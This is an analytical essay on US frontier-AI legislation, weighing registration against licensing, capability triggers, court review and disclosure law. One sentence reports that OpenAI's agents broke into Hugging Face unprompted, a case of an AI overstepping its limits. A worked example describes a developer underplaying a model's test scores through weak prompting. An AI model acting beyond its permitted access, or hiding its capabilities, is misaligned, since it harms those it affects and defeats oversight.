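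The main criticism in one LessWrong post is its title, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The text gives some support for this, since developers' fees would cover running the register but not supervising evaluators or preparing emergency orders, which need much more expertise.

### Three bills in December

Representative Lori Trahan announced a revision of the FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The same day, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presented the SAFE AI Act, which had become a discussion draft by early December. Senator Adam Schiff then introduced the MONITOR Act. Hashim and colleagues compare the three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department:

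| Bill | Who tests the models | Heaviest power |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Outside evaluators | Suspension: officials can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Refusal: models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Outside evaluators | Approval: no release without it |

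None of the three would override stronger state laws. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from requiring registration or approval before a model's release if the aim was to reduce catastrophic risk. That would have stopped New York from turning its filing duty into a licence. The revised approach would allow New York to do so, and a developer might then have to register with the federal government and also get a licence from the state.

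The SAFE AI Act is harder to classify than the MONITOR Act. Under it, government staff would test a model before its developer used it internally or released it, which goes further than any waiting period proposed so far. Whether this is licensing depends on whether the developer may go ahead if the tests run late.

Such delays would be more likely if government staff did the tests and Congress didn't fund enough staff. But the Institute for Security and Technology, discussing a different framework, noted that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

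The draft would also let the regulator limit how quickly a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of the company's research. A licence for each model can't do this, because it takes effect only when a model is ready. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something narrower on 30 November. Under his proposal, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

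The SAFE AI Act would introduce its powers in an awkward order. The Secretary could issue emergency orders, including orders to halt a model, almost immediately, but most other measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the bill became law in March 2027, most of the rules meant to make such orders unnecessary would not take effect until September 2028.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license AI companies as well as their riskiest systems. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would require an AI company worth at least $1 billion to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. Having Congress vote on individual companies would give well-connected ones an advantage unrelated to safety.

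### Testing a trigger

A trigger is a fact that brings a stronger power into force. If the law describes it in advance, developers can see what would bring stricter rules, and officials don't have to wait for a scandal. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes close to having one. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Department of Energy would have 360 days to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight. The bill text published by U.S. Congress requires the plan to recommend standards and licensing requirements based on test results. But the bill has no actual trigger, because Congress could debate the plan and then ignore it.

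Suppose that, under a registration law, a developer must give 30 days' notice before releasing any model that scores at least 50% on a secret test of 100 questions about virus experiments, and officials may object. Ostler's next model, Wren 3, would score 47% if officials could test it on an unlimited number of such questions.

Ostler could avoid the trigger by testing its model with plain prompts. Better prompting raised an earlier version's score from 41% to 62%, so officials or outside evaluators should run the test themselves, using the most effective methods known.

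The agency could game the test too. Because the questions are chosen partly by chance, Wren 3 has about a 31% chance of reaching 50% on any one test. An agency that wanted more power could test the model five times with new questions and have about an 84% chance of getting at least one result of 50% or more. If the law instead required officials to combine the five results, that chance would fall to about 10%, while a model with a true score of 62% would still almost certainly trigger the rule.

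Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that would let developers pay their outside evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to a Politico report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Even then, an evaluator might be lenient to keep a client for next year. It would be safer for the agency to assign evaluators and pay them from a fund that all developers pay into.

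A president who didn't want the finding made would be the hardest person to stop. Officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A White House that opposed regulation could prevent the test from being run, and one with a grudge against a company could have only that company's models tested. The law should therefore require officials to test every registered model by a deadline and publish whether each one crossed the line. Officials could still break the law, but the public would be able to see that they had.

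A trigger should also cover models already on sale. Otherwise a company that had released a dangerous model the week before the trigger took effect would benefit from a rule that delayed its competitors.

### Votes and expiry dates

Requiring the legislature to approve each new power protects developers from an agency expanding its own authority. Biometric Update reports that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies this safeguard to its definition of a covered system. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution.

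The drawback is that a joint resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. President Trump has repeatedly rejected AI regulation. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, which leaves them 31 and 11 votes short of two-thirds if everyone votes. A register created in 2027 that required such a vote before each step towards licensing could therefore remain only a register until at least 2029, whatever officials found in the filings, unless many Republicans voted with the Democrats or the President changed his mind.

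Congress could reverse the default so that a new power takes effect after a finding unless Congress votes it down within 60 days. That would protect the public better in an emergency, but developers would need a two-thirds majority to stop a power the President wanted. A reasonable compromise would be to let a waiting period begin automatically after a capability finding, since it delays a release by only a month. The powers to refuse a release or require approval beforehand would still need a vote.

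Expiry dates limit the damage from a wrong choice. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used one to protect the states. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the draft would have overridden state laws on building AI models for three years unless Congress renewed the rule. Congress could also put an expiry date on a power to block models. The register itself should have no expiry date, because if it lapsed, officials would have less information just when Congress had to decide whether to renew the stronger power.

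A short expiry date also gives opponents of the power a reason to delay. If the power to block models lasted two years, a developer with a dangerous model might hold it back for the last few months until the power expired. Congress could discourage this by letting existing orders run their full term after that date.

### Review by the courts

Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to justify an emergency order at the hearing, but would also choose who ran it. Afterwards, a court could overturn the order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Judges usually defer to an agency's technical judgment under this standard, so the hearing would be Ostler's best chance to argue that a test result was wrong. An independent hearing officer and a decision within a week would help Ostler more than a stronger right of appeal months later.

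The bill lets a company sue if officials restrict its model by some other route, but provides no way to challenge an agency that ignores a dangerous result. The DDT cases show that outsiders can sometimes force officials in court to use powers they would rather not use. For a registry with a trigger, Congress could allow outsiders to bring a narrow lawsuit of this kind. A judge could order officials to run an overdue test or publish its result, but could not decide whether the model was safe.

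## The arguments for preferring registration, tested

Supporters of registration give five reasons why a legislature that could build either system should start with a registry rather than go straight to licensing. They argue that officials don't yet know what standard a licence should enforce, that filing costs less, that companies have less to gain from influencing an office that can't refuse anyone, that American courts are more likely to accept a registry, and that a light law is easier to pass and repeal.

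In a 2024 article, Guha and colleagues compared four kinds of rule. For each, they asked whether the technical methods for it exist, whether the government could run it, and what damage it might do. They deliberately did not consider whether Congress would pass it.

| Rule | Technical problem | Problem for the agency | Possible damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Officials need expertise to know what matters and check it | Readers may trust incomplete information |
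| Registration | The threshold may not track risk | Too many filings, evasion and overlapping agencies | Less independent research on models |
| Licensing | It is hard to set standards without knowing how people will use a model | Officials must approve, monitor and revoke licences | Newcomers lose and established companies gain |
| Auditing | Experts haven't agreed on what to measure | Auditors must be independent of the companies they check | High costs |

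Licensing has all the difficulties of registration and more, because officials must find the models that need a licence and then decide which ones deserve it. But Guha and colleagues don't endorse registration either. They prefer incident reports and better oversight of private auditors. They also advise against a single new AI agency, since at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI.

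### Officials don't yet know what to require

The first argument is that a licence needs a standard and nobody has a good one for frontier models, so officials would do better to collect information than to enforce a bad standard.

Guha and colleagues offer good evidence that the standard is missing. Crash tests work because they copy how cars really crash. A general-purpose model has so many uses that even its developer can't list them in advance, so officials don't know what a test should copy. The FDA had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, but these have much narrower uses. Even for these devices, the agency is still working out how much a device may change after approval, and frontier models change more often and in more ways.

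The same article warns against acting on early fears. In 2010, the head of a biotechnology company announced what he called the first life form "out of a computer". Congress held a hearing, and some people feared that amateurs would build dangerous viruses at home, which hasn't happened so far. In 2023, MIT students got chatbots to name possible pandemic pathogens and suggest how to obtain them within an hour. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia. *Rules for Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, describes this kind of haste as "Ready! Fire! Aim!", a phrase it borrows from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency.

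The Wikipedia comparison is out of date because it concerned the chatbots of 2023. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to. The danger is now easier to believe in, but officials still have no agreed test for telling safe models from unsafe ones.

Supporters of licensing can answer that an agency doesn't need a finished standard. Export officials already decide many licences case by case. Frances Kelsey had no test for birth defects, but she kept thalidomide off the American market because the company hadn't shown that the drug was safe. A licence could also depend on things officials know how to check, such as how well a developer protects its model's weights from theft.

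This is a good answer for some licences. A government could reasonably license developers on their security today, but licensing a model on how dangerous it is would be much harder. No general-purpose model would pass if developers had to prove it safe in every use, so officials would have to decide how much less to require, and they have no standard for deciding that.

The argument also assumes that officials would learn what they need to know from a registry. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that reducing uncertainty is arguably the chief task of frontier regulation for now, but registration helps only if developers report honestly. Evidence from other fields is mixed. According to research that Guha and colleagues cite, hedge funds misreported less after the government introduced registration requirements. But in almost 55% of a sample of clinical trials, sponsors broke the rules for reporting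 results to a federal database. They risked penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials were reluctant to punish anyone.

Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register a safety test before running it, as researchers do with clinical trials, so that they could not quietly drop the test if the result was bad. Guha and colleagues also suggest "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under official supervision. Officials could learn about frontier models through a sandbox without a registry.

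### What it is worth to wait and learn

An example with invented numbers shows when it is better to learn whether frontier models are dangerous before licensing them. There is a 10% chance that they are. Licensing costs society 10 a year and prevents harm of 50 a year if the models are dangerous. A registry costs 1, runs for one year and reveals whether they are dangerous, but prevents no harm in that year.

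Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, in which case licensing brings a benefit of 50 a year. Licensing costs 10 a year, and registration costs 1. Licensing for two years then yields 2 × (0.1 × 50 − 10) = −10. Registering first, then licensing in the second year only if the danger is real, yields −1 + 0.1 × (50 − 10) = +3. The registry is worth having because it usually saves the cost of an unneeded licence.

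Suppose the harm in the first year would be 300 instead of 50. Licensing for two years yields (0.1 × 300 − 10) + (0.1 × 50 − 10) = +15. Registering first still yields +3, because registration doesn't reduce the first year's harm.

| Choice | First-year harm of 50 | First-year harm of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| License for two years | −10 | +15 |
| Register, then license only if the danger is real | +3 | +3 |
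| License, then stop after a year if the danger isn't real | −1 | +24 |

The last row assumes that officials would learn as much from a year of licence applications as from a registry, which is plausible because applicants would have to supply much the same information. Its values are 9 higher than those for two years of licensing in both columns. The difference is the value of being able to drop licensing if it turns out to be unnecessary.

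Licensing for two years beats registering first only if the first-year harm is above 180. If the legislature can drop the licence after a year, that threshold falls to 90. The choice therefore depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do before legislators can act on what they learn from the registry. Someone could expect AI to become extremely dangerous in ten years and still prefer to start with a registry, as long as the next year or two were fairly safe.

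The harm also has to be one that a licence would prevent. In their earlier brief, Guha and colleagues expected that setting up a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years. If it took the whole first year, the licensing law would prevent none of the 300. Preventing that harm would require an immediate pause on releases, which would probably cost more than 10.

The example similarly overstates the value of registration by assuming that the registry always finds the truth and the legislature always acts on it. If the registry detected a real danger half the time and the legislature acted on half of those findings, registering first would be worth −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0, which is no better than doing nothing.

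### Cost and newcomers

The second argument is that approval has large fixed costs, which big companies can bear more easily than small ones. Guha and colleagues cite a study of 63 new medicines that put the median cost of bringing one to market at $1.141 billion. That figure overstates the cost of approval because it includes research a company would have to do anyway. Another study found that new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies.

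The time licensing takes may matter more to AI developers than the money it costs. The FDA's median review of a drug application took 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018, the median for standard applications had fallen to 10.1 months, possibly because the agency had begun to accept weaker evidence. A new AI model could be well behind its competitors after ten months. The delay would be particularly hard on a start-up with a single model and no other income.

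At the frontier, a high threshold does more to protect newcomers than the choice between a registry and a licence. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), a law firm, cites Epoch AI's projection that about ten models will have been trained with at least 10^26 operations by 2026. If a licence applied only to those models, most start-ups would never need one. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training could also afford a long application.

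But in the same projection the number grows rapidly after 2026, so a fixed threshold would protect newcomers less each year. A registry would then do much less damage than a licence, though it would still impose a burden. When an executive order required federal agencies to list their own uses of AI, large agencies complied more easily than small ones. Guha and colleagues accept that onerous registration would also concentrate AI development in large organisations, but they expect licensing to concentrate it more.

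### Capture and favouritism

Companies have good reason to lobby an office that can keep their competitors off the market. Guha and colleagues cite research linking political spending by doctors' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health care occupations. They also describe how licensing in medicine, cosmetology and plumbing, combined with racist admission policies at unions and professional schools, reportedly shut out many Black Americans. Companies that want to keep others out have much less reason to lobby a registration office that must accept every complete filing.

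Studies of previously unregulated health care occupations, however, found that licensing improved the quality of service. Other research found that the benefits shrank as the requirements became stricter. A licence can therefore protect both patients and existing licence holders.

Companies can also influence a registry by lobbying over its threshold and questions before the law passes, and over enforcement afterwards. Officials can favour one developer over another without refusing anyone permission, by investigating one's late filing and ignoring the other's. A registry avoids creating a new gatekeeper, but it doesn't remove the powers officials already have. The events of June 2026 showed that American officials can hold back a model even when no law on AI licensing exists.

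One remedy is to let the public check both the companies and the officials. *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, from Asimov's Addendum, recommends using the disclosure system that Congress created for listed companies after the crash of 1929. Companies have to report their material risks so that investors can judge for themselves. But according to the article, listed companies disclose only platitudes. The system also depends on publication, whereas the 2023 and 2024 proposals would keep almost everything in the AI registry secret.

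### Compelled disclosure and prior restraint

Under the First Amendment, American courts are deeply suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid speech until an official approves it. If releasing a model counts as speech, requiring a licence to release it might be a prior restraint. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech.

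Courts have usually been more relaxed about laws that make businesses disclose facts, but this is changing. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
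- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** is the easiest to pass. The disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply the most lenient test to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial subject. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones in 2019. But courts later struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists' disagreement about the risk made the warnings controversial. Experts also disagree about whether a frontier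 model could cause a catastrophe.

Another Ninth Circuit case involved a law more like an AI registry. California had required online companies to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce those risks. The court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, because companies had to give opinions about what was harmful. The state would have kept the reports confidential, so confidentiality alone may not protect an AI registry from a similar challenge.

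The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of the data they use, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. But he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning.

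xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts feared a broad ruling could undo other disclosure laws. At the hearing on 18 November, however, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes.

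Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect the disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A registry could easily follow this advice when it asks for plain facts such as training compute. It would have the most trouble, as New York's safety frameworks do, with a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, which is probably what officials most want to read. The connection to a product is weakest for internal models that the developer never sells, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

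xAI has a second argument, based on property. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the company accuses California of violating the Fifth Amendment by forcing it to reveal trade secrets. A confidential registry avoids most of this problem, but the promise of secrecy may bind later governments. In 1984, the Supreme Court held that publishing pesticide data which a company had submitted under a legal guarantee of confidentiality could amount to taking its property. A legislature that might want to publish some entries later should not promise to keep all of them secret.

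These cases undermine the claim that disclosure is legally safe, but not the claim that it is safer than licensing. A licence application would require much the same information as a registry, so developers could raise the same objections to it, and could also object that licensing is a prior restraint.

### Passing a light law and repealing it

California's experience suggests that lighter laws pass more easily. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the state's first broad AI safety bill in 2024 because he considered it too burdensome. He then set up a group of experts, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which focuses on transparency and risk management.

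But the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would not have created a licence. As Ball and Ramakrishnan describe it, developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the attorney general could have sued for damages. SB 53 doesn't create a register either. The two bills are therefore good evidence that a lighter burden helps, but comparing them doesn't directly test registration against licensing.

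Even light rules meet strong resistance. According to the Hoover Institution, the voluntary scheme of June 2026 was a reduced version of an earlier draft, which President Trump withdrew because he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership in AI. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) point out that food companies resisted nutrition labels for decades and that General Motors spied on Ralph Nader, who had exposed dangerous cars. They support AB 2013 and compare the summaries it requires to a list of ingredients, but xAI went to court over those summaries. Guha and colleagues think disagreement over the details could lead Congress to do nothing, as it has on privacy and online platforms.

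A registration law is easy to repeal because few people build their careers on a filing duty, whereas states have rarely abolished an occupational licence. This protects the public if the law is bad, but it also makes a useful registry fragile. President Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers ended on his successor's first day in office. If officials need several years to learn anything from a registry, it has to survive at least one change of government.

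An automatic expiry date would make a licensing requirement easier to reverse. As the example showed, it would also remove much of the registry's advantage, as long as the legislature renewed the requirement only if the danger was real.

### The case that a record is too little

Some opponents think registration is too weak for this technology. Even a regulator with complete records on a dangerous model can't recall its weights once people have downloaded them, or reverse an epidemic that someone started with its help. By the time regulators can tell from the registry that the danger is real, the worst harm may already have happened.

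The arithmetic supports licensing if the harm is large enough. In the example, a licence that the legislature can drop after a year is better than a registry whenever the chance of danger multiplied by the first-year harm is more than 9, the difference between their costs. Someone who puts the chance at only one in a thousand therefore still has reason to want licensing now if the first-year harm would be above 9,000.

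But the same reasoning could justify a licence for almost any technology for which people can imagine a terrible accident, including synthetic biology in 2010. Supporters of immediate licensing need evidence that such a disaster is possible within the next year or two and that a licence would stop it. Relevant evidence includes realistic tests of whether models help people make weapons and incidents in which a developer lost control of a model. A forecast about much more advanced AI in 2040 is a reason to prepare a licensing law, but gives little reason to start with licensing.

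These opponents also fear that a registry would delay stronger law. A legislature may take up AI only once in several years, perhaps after an accident, and a registry would let it claim to have solved the problem. Guha and colleagues similarly argue that disclosure can be politically attractive because nobody has to take direct action. American regulatory history gives this fear some support. The light rule for new chemicals lasted 40 years, and the one for drugs lasted 24. But nobody knows whether Congress would have passed stricter laws sooner without them, and in California in 2024 the alternative to a lighter law was no law.

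Hadfield and colleagues' partial answer was that existing laws already prohibit many of the most troubling things people could do with these models. That helps against a criminal who fears prison, but much less against an accident or a model that acts without instructions.

### The case that even a record is too much

Opponents of any registry predict instead that it will bring licensing closer and damage open research in the meantime. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation*, a blog post from March 2024, for example, calls prior approval "massively onerous" and credits open-source work with most of the recent progress in AI safety. It argues that regulation should favour new entrants because AI is safer when power is spread among more developers.

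Guha and colleagues offer some evidence that openness is valuable. Much of what outsiders know about large models comes from academic research and open projects. In cybersecurity, OSS-Fuzz has found more than 30,000 problems by continuously scanning open-source software, and researchers around the world contribute to such efforts. A filing duty that discouraged these contributors could leave the government knowing less than before.

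Software is an imperfect comparison, because a programmer can fix a flaw by publishing a new version, while anyone with a copy of a dangerous model can keep using it. A threshold set at the frontier would also exempt nearly all of the more than 120,000 models that Hugging Face hosted when Guha and colleagues wrote.

The threat to open research is more realistic when researchers modify a frontier model that somebody else has published. A university group might need a lawyer to find out whether the original developer's compute counted as its own, and could decide to study a weaker model instead. Legislators could prevent this by counting only the compute the group itself used, or by exempting modified models that nobody releases.

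The prediction that registration will become licensing is harder to test. This did happen in several American industries, but no study shows how often it happens. Opponents would have a stronger case if they could show that a filing duty had already changed researchers' work, for example by counting the projects abandoned or moved abroad after California's law took effect in January 2026.
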